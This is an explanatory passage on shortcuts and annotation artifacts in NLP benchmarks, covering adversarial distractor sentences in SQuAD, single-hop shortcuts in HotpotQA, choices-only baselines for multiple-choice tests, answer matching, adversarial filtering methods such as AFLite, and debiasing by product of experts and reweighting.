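A year earlier, Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had found a weakness that neither baseline could detect. They suspected that models were looking for a sentence that shared words with the question, without checking whether it answered the question. To test this, they added a misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. Their main method, AddSent, works as follows:

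1. Change the meaning of the question by replacing some words with opposites or similar names. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the real one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
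4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar, and have others reject any sentence that contradicts the right answer.

AddSent adds a sentence to the passage without changing the right answer, since the sentence is about something else. It tries up to five corrected versions of the sentence on a model and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

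People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of this drop comes from the scoring method. If people answer five versions of a question and only the worst answer counts, their occasional mistakes will lower the score. When one approved sentence was chosen at random instead, people lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost about 29 on average.

When one of the four main models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, it took the new answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of cases. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) measured how much each word of the question contributed to a network's answer. Added sentences fooled the network when they changed a word of the question that it had given little weight. HANS exposed a similar overlap shortcut in NLI models.

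Training on such sentences helped less than it first appeared to. Jia and Liang retrained one model with unedited AddSent sentences, and its F1 on the AddSent test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It seemed to have learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

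### Two-paragraph questions that need only one

If many SQuAD questions can be answered by matching a single sentence, one remedy is to ask multi-hop questions, which need facts from several places. For HotpotQA, crowd workers wrote questions meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. The model receives those two paragraphs and eight distractors, which a program selects because they share words with the question.

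Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) argued in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* that a question with two parts doesn't necessarily take two steps to answer. They used the example of a question about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve was established to protect. The paragraph on the reserve identifies the animal as the bonobo, and another paragraph gives its former name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without reading about the reserve.

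Min and colleagues built a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately and takes the answer from the one it scores as most likely to contain it. The model can't combine information from two paragraphs, yet it got an F1 of 67.1, close to the 69.8 of the best published system. They also gave people 200 questions without the first of the two paragraphs. These people got an F1 of 82.1, compared with 87.4 for people who had all ten paragraphs.

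An F1 of 67 doesn't mean that two thirds of the questions need only one paragraph, because a model can sometimes guess between two or three suitable answers. To get a better idea, Min and colleagues sorted 100 questions by hand:

- 27 really needed both paragraphs.
- 35 needed only one because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example.
- 26 contained redundant information. One asks who founded Kaiser Ventures and adds that he was the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
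- 8 had just one part to begin with.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

The program that chose the paragraphs created the shortcut in the 35 questions with weak distractors. Min and colleagues tried to fix this by using the eight paragraphs most likely to mislead their own model as distractors. The model's F1 fell to 46.8, but recovered to 60.1 after retraining with distractors chosen the same way. Much of the initial drop therefore came from the change in distractors, not from any new need to combine paragraphs.

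Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, scored every sentence separately. Their model picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random choice. The 57.2% somewhat overstates how many questions can be answered from one sentence, since finding a sentence that contains the answer is easier than giving the answer.

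WikiHop, which researchers built from a knowledge base, has a stronger shortcut. Its questions give an entity and a relation, such as a person and "employer", and the model picks the other entity from a list. A model with no passages at all got 59.7% right. That beat one published system that used the passages (56.0%) and was only about 5 points below the best system in the comparison (64.8%). Nobody wrote the wrong candidates to mislead, and many are implausible. In one question about a person's employer, only one candidate is an organisation that could employ anyone.

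### Models that already know the answer

Question-only scores mean something different for current large language models, which can often answer from what they learned elsewhere. Kaushik and Lipton's models had to learn from a benchmark's training questions. In *LastingBench*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the HotpotQA questions without any paragraphs. It answered 41% of them exactly right, compared with 69% when it had the paragraphs. On 2WikiMQA, another multi-hop dataset, the scores were 35% and 72%.

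Fang and colleagues attribute this to models memorising the benchmarks. That may be part of the reason, but HotpotQA's answers come from Wikipedia, so a model could know them without having seen the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) makes this point about tests of search agents and notes that the usual checks for copied test items can't detect such knowledge. Removing the benchmark from the training data would not remove this knowledge either.

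In another test, Fang and colleagues changed the questions so that the original answers were no longer right. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer for 40% of the HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o did so for 18%. They treat this as another sign of memorisation, but a model that overlooks the changed words, as the SQuAD models did in 2017, would also find the old answer in the paragraphs.

To keep models from answering from memory, Fang and colleagues rewrote the evidence to contradict facts a model had learned in training, for example by replacing "Dubai" with "Mars". Most models scored lower on the rewritten benchmarks. Some of the decline may have occurred because the new facts were strange. When the new answers were random instead of chosen to conflict with what a model had learned, scores on HotpotQA fell less, even though having memorized the old answer didn't help in either case.

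Anonymising has also been used in training. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text so that they learn few facts about the world. Without passages, one such model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 1.8% of SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 33.4% for a model trained on ordinary text. The second score is further evidence that QANet's question-only score of 4.0 was a poor measure of whether SQuAD's questions can be answered without their passages.

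Several recent benchmarks for long documents report scores with the document removed. In *MGAL* (2026), average accuracy over 12 models falls from 73% to 31%. In *LC-Eval* (2025), GPT-4o's score falls only from 75.9 to 56.4, so it keeps about three-quarters of its score without the documents. GPT-4o also generated that benchmark's data, which may have favoured questions it could already answer.

Other designers remove such questions before publication. For *RECON* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, three models attempted all 1,604 questions without the case files, and the designers dropped the 190 that several models answered correctly. *RECON* points out that this filtering biases the three models' no-file scores on the remaining questions downwards.

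*XL-DocBench* (2026), which has questions on documents of up to 2,303 pages, combines a filter of this kind with a check for one-paragraph shortcuts. Its designers gave each candidate question to a language model without any document and rejected it if the model could infer the answer. This was the largest single reason for rejection, and only 1,519 of 3,550 candidates made it into the benchmark. For questions meant to draw on several sections, they also removed one section at a time. If U is the set of sections, a question q passes only if

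for every section u in U, q is not answerable from U without u.

This applies Min and colleagues' test with people to every section in turn. A language model judged whether each question was still answerable, and it seems to have missed some shortcuts, since human experts later marked only one page of evidence for 27% of the questions that were kept. The filter without documents can also miss cues because its judge, like the one in SEA-NLI's check, was not trained on the benchmark's own questions.

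A model may still be able to skip steps on a question that passes all these checks. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes language models that go directly from the first entity in a chain to the last because they have learned to associate the two. A correct final answer doesn't show whether a model followed the steps in between. *Omanic* (2026) therefore splits each of its 967 four-step questions into four simpler ones with their own answers, so that researchers can check which steps a model gets right.

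## Multiple-choice questions answered from the options alone

MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with ten options each, has a question about which parts of a typical eukaryotic cell are missing from a bacterial cell. Nine of the options list three things, and the right one lists six. A reader could pick it without knowing any biology or seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give this as an example of a cue that a program can use without the question.

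A Story Cloze item is a multiple-choice question with a story as the prompt and two endings as the options, so the choices-only baseline, which leaves out the question, is the current version of the ending-only test, which left out the story.

The cues also arise in much the same way. Someone has to write distractors, which are wrong but plausible options. They don't have to be complete enough to defend, as the right answer does, and they often have a different author. MMLU-Pro took questions from an older benchmark, MMLU, and used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options from four to ten. The model therefore wrote about two thirds of the distractors but none of the original right answers. Any difference between its style and that of the exam writers can help a program find the answer.

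### Prompting a model without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) ran the first broad choices-only test of prompted language models in *Artifacts or Abduction*. They tested Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and the much smaller Phi-2 on MMLU, ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a short text). In HellaSwag, people wrote the right continuations and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Each prompt contained 5 to 25 solved examples without their questions, then the four options of a new item.

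Given only the answer options, the models scored significantly above the majority baseline of about 25% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama scored 58.5%. The models were shown few examples, so they must have relied mostly on what they had learned in training. Larger Llama models did better than smaller ones.

Balepur and colleagues examined three explanations, one of which was that the models had memorised the test items. To check this, they kept the question but repeated the right answer four times, left the options blank or omitted them, so that nothing distinguished one option from another. A model that had memorised the letter of the right answer could still give it. The models beat the baseline only once, and only slightly. This is good evidence against memorised letters, but it doesn't rule out memorised answer text, because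 a model that had memorised only the text would also have failed the test.

Another explanation was that the models used patterns in the options. A model might avoid any option containing "always", or it might compare the options and choose the only even number among three odd ones. To separate cues within a single option from comparisons between options, the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A model scored 1/k if it accepted k options including the right one, 0 if it accepted only wrong ones, and 1/4 if it rejected all four.

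Without the question, models did worse on ARC and MMLU when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all four together, so comparing options seems to help. The unfamiliar single-option format may account for part of the difference. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time. The researchers left Falcon out of this comparison because it did very badly with single options, even when it had the question.

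### Working out the missing question

The third explanation was that a model can infer the question from the options. In one ARC item, the four options are that rubber is used as a transmitter, helps to ground people, is a nonconductor, or is a conductor. The original question was why electricians wear rubber boots and gloves. Given only the options, Falcon produced the question "Why are rubber-soled shoes worn by people who work with electrical equipment?" and chose the right answer.

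Falcon had to know something about rubber and electricity to do this, which is largely what the item was supposed to test. Choosing the longest option doesn't require that knowledge. A choices-only score is therefore weaker evidence against a benchmark when the model gets it by inferring the questions than when it relies on length or style. It is still a problem if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model reads the question carefully, for instance when several options are true but only one answers the question.

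Balepur and colleagues measured this ability by having each model write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was close to the ordinary choices-only score. When they replaced the model's question with a random one, accuracy fell in 11 of 12 cases, so the models made some use of the questions they had written.

They also read 100 of Llama's questions for ARC and had a person answer them with the help of a search engine:

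| Llama's question | Share of questions | Person's score on the original item |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original | 28% | 100% |
| Different, but one or more options answer it | 57% | 29.3% |
| No option answers it | 15% | 0% |

The person's overall score would be

0.28 × 100 + 0.57 × 29.3 + 0.15 × 0 ≈ 45%,

well above the 25% expected from guessing. Almost all of the benefit came from the 28 questions that Llama had recovered, since 29.3% is barely better than chance.

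A model that can infer a question when asked doesn't necessarily do so whenever it sees only options. If it did, the two methods should succeed on mostly the same items. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Inferring the question is probably one of several things the models do.

### Training a model on the options

Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on items it had not seen in training. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between chance and a perfect score it closed, the same measure used in the earlier comparison of inference datasets.

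| Benchmark | Chance | Trained on options alone | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% | 46% |

The questions in MMMU-Pro are about images, and the model received neither the image nor the question. SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions that experts wrote with help from language models.

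The scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro are similar, but the model covered nearly twice as much of the distance on MMLU-Pro. This fits the suspicion that GPT-4 Turbo's distractors introduced new cues, although the two benchmarks differ in other ways. Having one author write every option doesn't remove the cues. The trained model still got 61% on an imitation of MMLU for which a language model wrote all the questions and options.

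The same Qwen3-4B model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without training it. As with the untrained models in the SEA-NLI check, this score shows only how well a particular model can guess from what it already knows. Here, that guessing includes inferring the question. The trained score indicates how easily a program can tell the dataset's right options from its wrong ones.

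A comparison by Balepur and colleagues shows that either a trained model or a prompted one can score higher from the options alone. They trained T5-Large, an older and smaller language model, on the options of two benchmarks. It scored 72.1% on HellaSwag, compared with 58.5% for the prompted Llama, but close to the majority baseline on ARC, where the prompted models did better. They concluded that the larger models succeeded on ARC because of their knowledge, while HellaSwag's options contain strong cues. But ARC has far fewer training questions than HellaSwag, so T5 may have had too little data to learn its weak cues.

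GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag selected to be cleaner, shows the risk of relying on prompted scores when repairing a benchmark. Without the question, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored 6 points higher.

### Which successes count as shortcuts?

In 2026, Balepur and Rudinger returned to the problem with a larger group. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, present a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice items for several flaws. To detect shortcuts, it proceeds as follows:

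1. Give the options, without the question, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
2. Ask each model to choose an answer and then guess the missing question.
3. Have another model judge whether the guessed question matches the original.
4. Flag the item if the models chose the right answer but failed to recover the question, taking a majority vote of the three.

The researchers applied this to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

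| Benchmark | Solved from the options | Flagged as having a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52% | 23% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |
| All items from the 12 benchmarks | 49% | 12% |

By this count, about three quarters of the successes don't indicate a shortcut. On MMLU, the three large models scored 49% without any training on its options, while the small model that Chandak and colleagues had trained on them scored 39%. One would expect this if much of the large models' success comes from knowledge and from inferring the questions.

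The 12% is a rough estimate of how common shortcuts are, because the rule can err in both directions. PIQA has two options per item, so a model that guesses will be right half the time, and the toolkit will flag many of those lucky guesses. Recovering a question also doesn't prove that a model used it. One TruthfulQA item offers "The watermelon seeds pass through your digestive system" and "You grow watermelons in your stomach". A model could choose the first because of its style, or because it is obviously true, and still guess the question afterwards. It might also remember the question, since the same audit found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online.

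The judging step also adds some error. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 82% of the validation items, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (84%).

Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models, even though the top two were only 0.4 points apart. The flagged items were also no easier for models that had the question, with accuracy across the benchmarks averaging 73% on flagged items and 77% on the rest. This doesn't establish that shortcuts are harmless, because the unflagged items include all those whose options revealed the question, and such items may be easy for other reasons. Without the check on inferred questions, the difference reverses, with the ten models averaging 84.5% on items solved from the options and 69.0% on the others.

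BenchMarker also found that adding distractors can introduce other flaws. One MMLU-Pro question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but a language model added "does not change", which means the same thing, as a wrong option. The toolkit flagged 22% of MMLU-Pro items as having more than one correct answer, compared with 10% of MMLU items. Removing items with at least two writing errors moved some models by up to two places in the ranking.

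### Pruning TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA's questions originally had several wrong options each, and in 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a program could do well by looking for the odd one out. Its developers then released a version with one right and one wrong answer per question. Qwen3-4B's score of 83% on this version is hard to interpret, because the model may have relied on facts learned in training, such as that watermelons don't grow in people's stomachs, rather than on cues in the options.

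*Judging by the Cover* avoids this difficulty by using six features that don't depend on the subject matter: the number of negation words, whether the answer starts with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, their average length, and how varied they are. A logistic regression on these features distinguished right answers from wrong ones 68.9% of the time. Negation mattered most. For example, "nothing" occurs in 61 right answers and no wrong ones.

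The cue comes from TruthfulQA's subject matter, because the true answer to a question about a misconception or superstition is often that nothing happens. But a model that had only learned to deny things would get credit for being truthful.

The paper's remedy, Audit-Prune, gives each pair of answers i the score

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δᵢ_f|,

where β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f and Δᵢ_f is the standardised difference between the pair's right and wrong answers. The sum includes only features on which the pair follows the general trend, such as more negation in the right answer. Audit-Prune removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats this until the classifier is close to chance. It then puts back any pairs it can without exceeding the limit.

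Pruning left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%. The ranking of fourteen language models changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.915 between the pruned and full sets. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, but 8% of them fell below 0.915, so there is little sign that the cues had distorted the ranking. Pruning changed the mix of subjects, keeping only 6 of the 22 pairs about superstitions but all 9 about subjective matters.

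The cues did more harm when TruthfulQA served as training data. The researchers created 131 pairs with the style reversed, so false answers began with a negation and true ones were plain statements. A classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B got 26.7% of these right after training on the full benchmark and 45.0% after training on the pruned one. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, it got 63.4% right after training on the full benchmark and 61.1% after training on the pruned one. Five of the nine classifiers tested did significantly better on the reversed pairs after training on the pruned benchmark.

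The problem was much worse in HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting invented answers. The same features identified the right answers with 94.4% accuracy, mainly because the invented answers averaged 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. On PIQA, the features were barely better than guessing, at 50.2% accuracy, although the three large models in BenchMarker solved 88% of its items from the options alone. Knowledge of which physical actions make sense probably explains most of that success. PIQA or the pruned TruthfulQA may still contain cues that the six features don't measure.

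### Asking for the answer without the options

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, which removes the options instead of trying to balance them. The model receives only the question and generates an answer. A second model then receives the question, the right answer and the first model's response, and checks whether the two answers match. The second model only has to identify the same answer in different words, which doesn't require solving the problem.

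They first tested the idea on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can check reliably whether two answers are equal. They measured how well each grading method agreed with this program using Scott's pi:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of items on which two gradings agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

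| Grading method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without the right answer | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Most of the disagreement in the last row came from questions that the model got right with options but couldn't answer without them. The model may have used cues in the options, but it could also have guessed, or noticed a mistake when its result wasn't among them. The low agreement is strong evidence that multiple choice is a different and easier task, but it doesn't measure how often models use cues.

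Two of the researchers hand-graded free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Even grades from the small model Qwen3-4B matched theirs almost as closely as theirs matched each other. Switching to free answers changed the ranking of several models and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points.

Answer matching requires running a second model, but evaluating 17 models this way cost no more overall than using multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when given options.

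The larger drawback of answer matching is that it can't use many multiple-choice questions, because they make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is correct?") or have several acceptable answers. Keeping only specific questions with a single answer removed more than half of the data and shifted the balance towards science and mathematics, away from subjects such as law and history. Answer matching also doesn't suit tasks like translation or summarising, where good answers can differ widely.

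Answer matching also makes every score depend on the grading model. Llama 2 7B, from 2023, was not reliable enough to grade answers. Rankings were stable across the three newer graders tested, and none appeared to favour its own answers, but nobody tested what happens when a model tries to fool the grader. The grader is instructed to accept a response that adds other possible correct answers, provided it covers the reference answer, so a model might gain credit by listing several candidates. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, because a model that does well only under answer matching would be suspect.

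## Filtering, balancing and reweighting data that already contain cues

Gururangan and colleagues warned in 2018 that repairing a dataset such as SNLI by deleting the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right could create new cues. Their example was the word "no", a strong sign of contradiction. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains it, "no" appears only in entailment and neutral hypotheses, so it becomes a sign that the answer is not contradiction.

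Liu and colleagues report that 82.7% of the SNLI hypotheses containing the word "no" are contradictions. The table applies that share to 1,000 such hypotheses, and the split between the other two labels is invented.

| Hypotheses with "no" | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 83 | 90 | 827 |
| After deleting the contradictions | 83 | 90 | 0 |
| After balancing the labels | 83 | 83 | 83 |

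A program trained on the second row learns never to answer "contradiction" when a sentence contains "no", and would be wrong on 827 of the original 1,000 items. Balancing avoids this, and Gururangan and colleagues preferred it to deletion, but here it discards 751 of the 1,000 items. It also has to work for every other word at the same time, and removing an item changes the counts for the other words in its sentence.

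Their second worry was that removing easy items also removes real inferences. For example, a model can't learn that a dog is an animal if filtering removes every pair that shows it.

Liu and colleagues removed training items that contained cue phrases, such as "There are no", instead of single cue words, so most other uses of "no" remained. With a moderate threshold, this kept 67% of SNLI's training set. The ESIM network trained on these items got 70.9% on their Hard items, whose strong patterns all point to the wrong label, compared with 68.2% after training on everything and 67.9% after training on a random 67%. The gain is small, but it came with less training data. They did not train a hypothesis-only model on the remaining items, which would have shown whether the deletions had left new cues.

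### SWAG: replacing wrong answers that look wrong

Researchers can repair multiple-choice data differently, by keeping a question and replacing its wrong answers. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this called adversarial filtering. Roy Schwartz, who had helped find the cues in both story endings and SNLI, also worked on the paper.

SWAG's questions come from video captions. A program gets one caption and the start of the next, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and chooses between four endings. The right one is usually the real caption, here "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". A language model wrote the wrong ones, including "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll". The filtering works as follows:

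1. Generate 1,023 endings for each context and take nine of them as the current wrong endings.
2. Split the contexts at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train classifiers on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the second part, find wrong endings that the classifiers score below the real one. Replace two per context with unused endings that score higher.
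5. Make a new random split and repeat until the classifiers stop getting worse.

The classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length, common words, parts of speech and the probability of the text under a language model. Their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed nonsensical endings and those that fitted too well, which left 113,000 questions with three wrong endings each.

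The best program in the paper got 59.2%, while five people voting together got 88% on a sample of 100 questions. But a network using ELMo, a set of word vectors that take context into account, got about 43% from the endings alone, where chance is 25%. The endings therefore still contained cues that the filter's own, weaker classifiers had missed. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artifacts probably remained, and suggested running the filter again as models improved.

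### HellaSwag: better generators and better filters

BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG, close to the human score. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why. Without the context, BERT still got 74.8%. Shuffling the words of each ending while keeping the context lowered its accuracy by less than 10 points. With no context and shuffled endings, it got 60.4%, more than the best program in the original SWAG paper had scored on the unaltered questions. BERT had evidently learned to recognise the word choices of the language model that wrote the wrong endings.

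They then reran the filter with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never dropped below about 75%, however many endings the filter replaced. On endings from GPT, a newer language model, it dropped below 30%. So a better filter alone could not have fixed SWAG, because nearly all the endings its language model generated were recognisable as machine-written.

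HellaSwag uses GPT to write the endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It adds passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, to the video captions. After filtering, BERT's accuracy on WikiHow settled at about 35% for one-sentence endings, 40% for two sentences and 50% for three, because longer generated endings are more likely to contain signs that a machine wrote them. Longer endings also give people more chances to notice mistakes, and the designers chose two sentences.

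The video captions show that a filter can damage a test if nobody checks its output. Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy on them to 25.5%, but people got only 60%, because many of the remaining wrong endings were reasonable continuations. After crowd workers replaced endings over several rounds, human accuracy rose to 94%, and BERT's rose as well. On the finished dataset of 70,000 questions, people got 95.6% and BERT-Large got 47.3%.

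To see what happens when a later model is stronger than the filter, Zellers and colleagues also tested BERT-Large on WikiHow questions filtered with the smaller BERT-Base. It got 63%. They took this as a sign that HellaSwag would stay hard for some time, and estimated that reaching human accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of computing on one graphics card unless algorithms improved. By 2025, Chandak and colleagues found that a model with four billion parameters could get 87% from HellaSwag's endings alone, so the filtered data still contained cues that BERT had been unable to find.

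### AFLite: deleting predictable items

Adversarial filtering needs a supply of spare wrong answers, which an NLI dataset doesn't have. It also retrains its classifiers in every round, which is expensive with a network like BERT. *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a large set of pronoun problems, solved both difficulties with AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed the method and applied it to SNLI:

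1. Train a network such as RoBERTa on a tenth of the training data, then set that tenth aside.
2. Use the network to turn each remaining item into a vector, once and for all.
3. Split the items at random 64 times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on 50,000 vectors and let it label the rest.
4. Give each item i a predictability score:

p(i) = correct labels for i while held out / all labels for i while held out.

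5. Delete up to 10,000 of the items with the highest scores, provided they score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat from the third step until fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75.

An item that the classifiers label 40 times and get right 36 times scores 0.9, so it is likely to be removed. This works without anyone specifying the cues in advance. The repetition also makes the remaining items harder. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered once with a single model and kept the same number of items, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the result, about 10 points more than with the full procedure.

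The table shows accuracy on SNLI's development set before and after filtering with three networks. Each model was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on.

| | Original | Random subset for training | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
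| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 53.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 109,000 | 92,000 |

Training on less data explains only about 4 points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. The hypothesis-only score fell by 23.5 points, so the filter removed many cues in the hypotheses. It is harder to tell how many remain, because Le Bras and colleagues do not report the majority baseline. It may be well above a third, since they note that the filtered data contain many more neutral items than contradictions.

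Human accuracy fell 10 points after filtering, which suggests that AFLite also removes sound items and keeps doubtful ones. It removed a pair whose premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles", a valid entailment. It kept a pair with the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", which is labelled neutral, though many readers would choose entailment. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the method may delete items that are easy for legitimate reasons, as Gururangan and colleagues had feared.

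Filtering looks more useful for preparing training data. RoBERTa was trained on the 182,000 items kept by a milder filter, then tested on the non-entailments in HANS, where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 items | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
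| Filtered 182,000 items | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Models trained on a well-chosen third of the data did better than models trained on all of it. The last score varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points, but the subsequence result is fairly reliable. On other specially written tests, models trained on the filtered data did about as well as those trained on the full set.

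### Whose difficulty does a filtered test measure?

A filter keeps the items that are hard for its own model, but different items might be hard for another model. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 questions right and make their mistakes independently. If researchers keep only the ten questions that the first model gets wrong, it scores 0% and the second scores about 90%, although they are equally good. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argued that such filtering rewards researchers for building models that are "different without being better". A filter can also delete every item that tests a skill its model already has, even if the task requires that skill.

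Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how serious this is. They filtered the evaluation data of SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, and scored all 18 on each filtered set. They did not change the scored models' training data.

Stronger filters generally lowered all models' scores, so the selected items are hard for more than one model. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after the strongest filter was applied. However, the models' ranking changed from filter to filter. A model usually fell several places, and never rose, when the filter used the same pretrained network as the model.

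Part of this instability is unavoidable, because when 18 models all score between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places in the ranking. On the two multiple-choice datasets, where scores stayed further above chance, the stronger models still tended to score higher. HellaSwag also seems to be a milder case, since it was filtered with BERT-Large, which still beat every other model in the paper, although BERT-Large might have led by more with another filter.

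Filtering can also leave a dataset with a larger share of disputed labels. Five workers labelled each evaluation item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the filter, the less the workers agreed about the items it kept. Those items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several models into one filter could make it fairer, but this would not help with disputed labels, because every filter kept a disproportionate share of them. Comparing the models' answers with the full distribution of human labels might help.

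### Correcting for cues during training

Other researchers leave the data alone and change how a model learns from them. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, first train a model that has access only to known cues. They then train the main model to supply what the first one is missing. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) presents the same idea as a product of experts. For each label y, training uses the combined probability

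p(y) ∝ p_bias(y) · p_model(y),

where p_bias comes from the cue-based model and p_model from the main one. The symbol ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. At test time, researchers drop the cue-based model and use the main model by itself.

To see why this helps, let s be the main model's raw score for the correct label. The usual training loss is −log p(correct), and its gradient with respect to s is

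p(correct) − 1.

The size of this number determines how strongly the item pushes the model to raise the score. Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label a probability of 1/3. Multiplying by 1/3 for every label has no effect after rescaling, so the combined probability is p_bias.

| What the hypothesis suggests | p_bias for the correct label | Push in ordinary training | Push with the product |
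|---|---|---|---|
| The correct label, as with "Nobody is sleeping" for a contradiction | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| A wrong label | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

When the cue predicts an item's label correctly, the combined prediction is already nearly right, so the item has less than a sixth of its usual influence on training. Items for which the cue predicts the wrong label have more influence than usual. Learning the cue therefore reduces the main model's loss little, and the model has to learn something else that explains the labels.

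Zhang, Bai and colleagues pursued the same goal with weights. Their *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) gives each training item the weight 1 / P(y | h), where P(y | h) is the probability of its label given only the hypothesis. Take 100 items with similar hypotheses, of which 90 are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailments. The total weights are

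90 / 0.90 = 100, 5 / 0.05 = 100 and 5 / 0.05 = 100,

so the three labels count equally and nobody has to delete anything. The difficulty is that an item with an estimated probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000, and such estimates are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues therefore used

w = 1 / ((1 − ε) · P(y | h) + ε).

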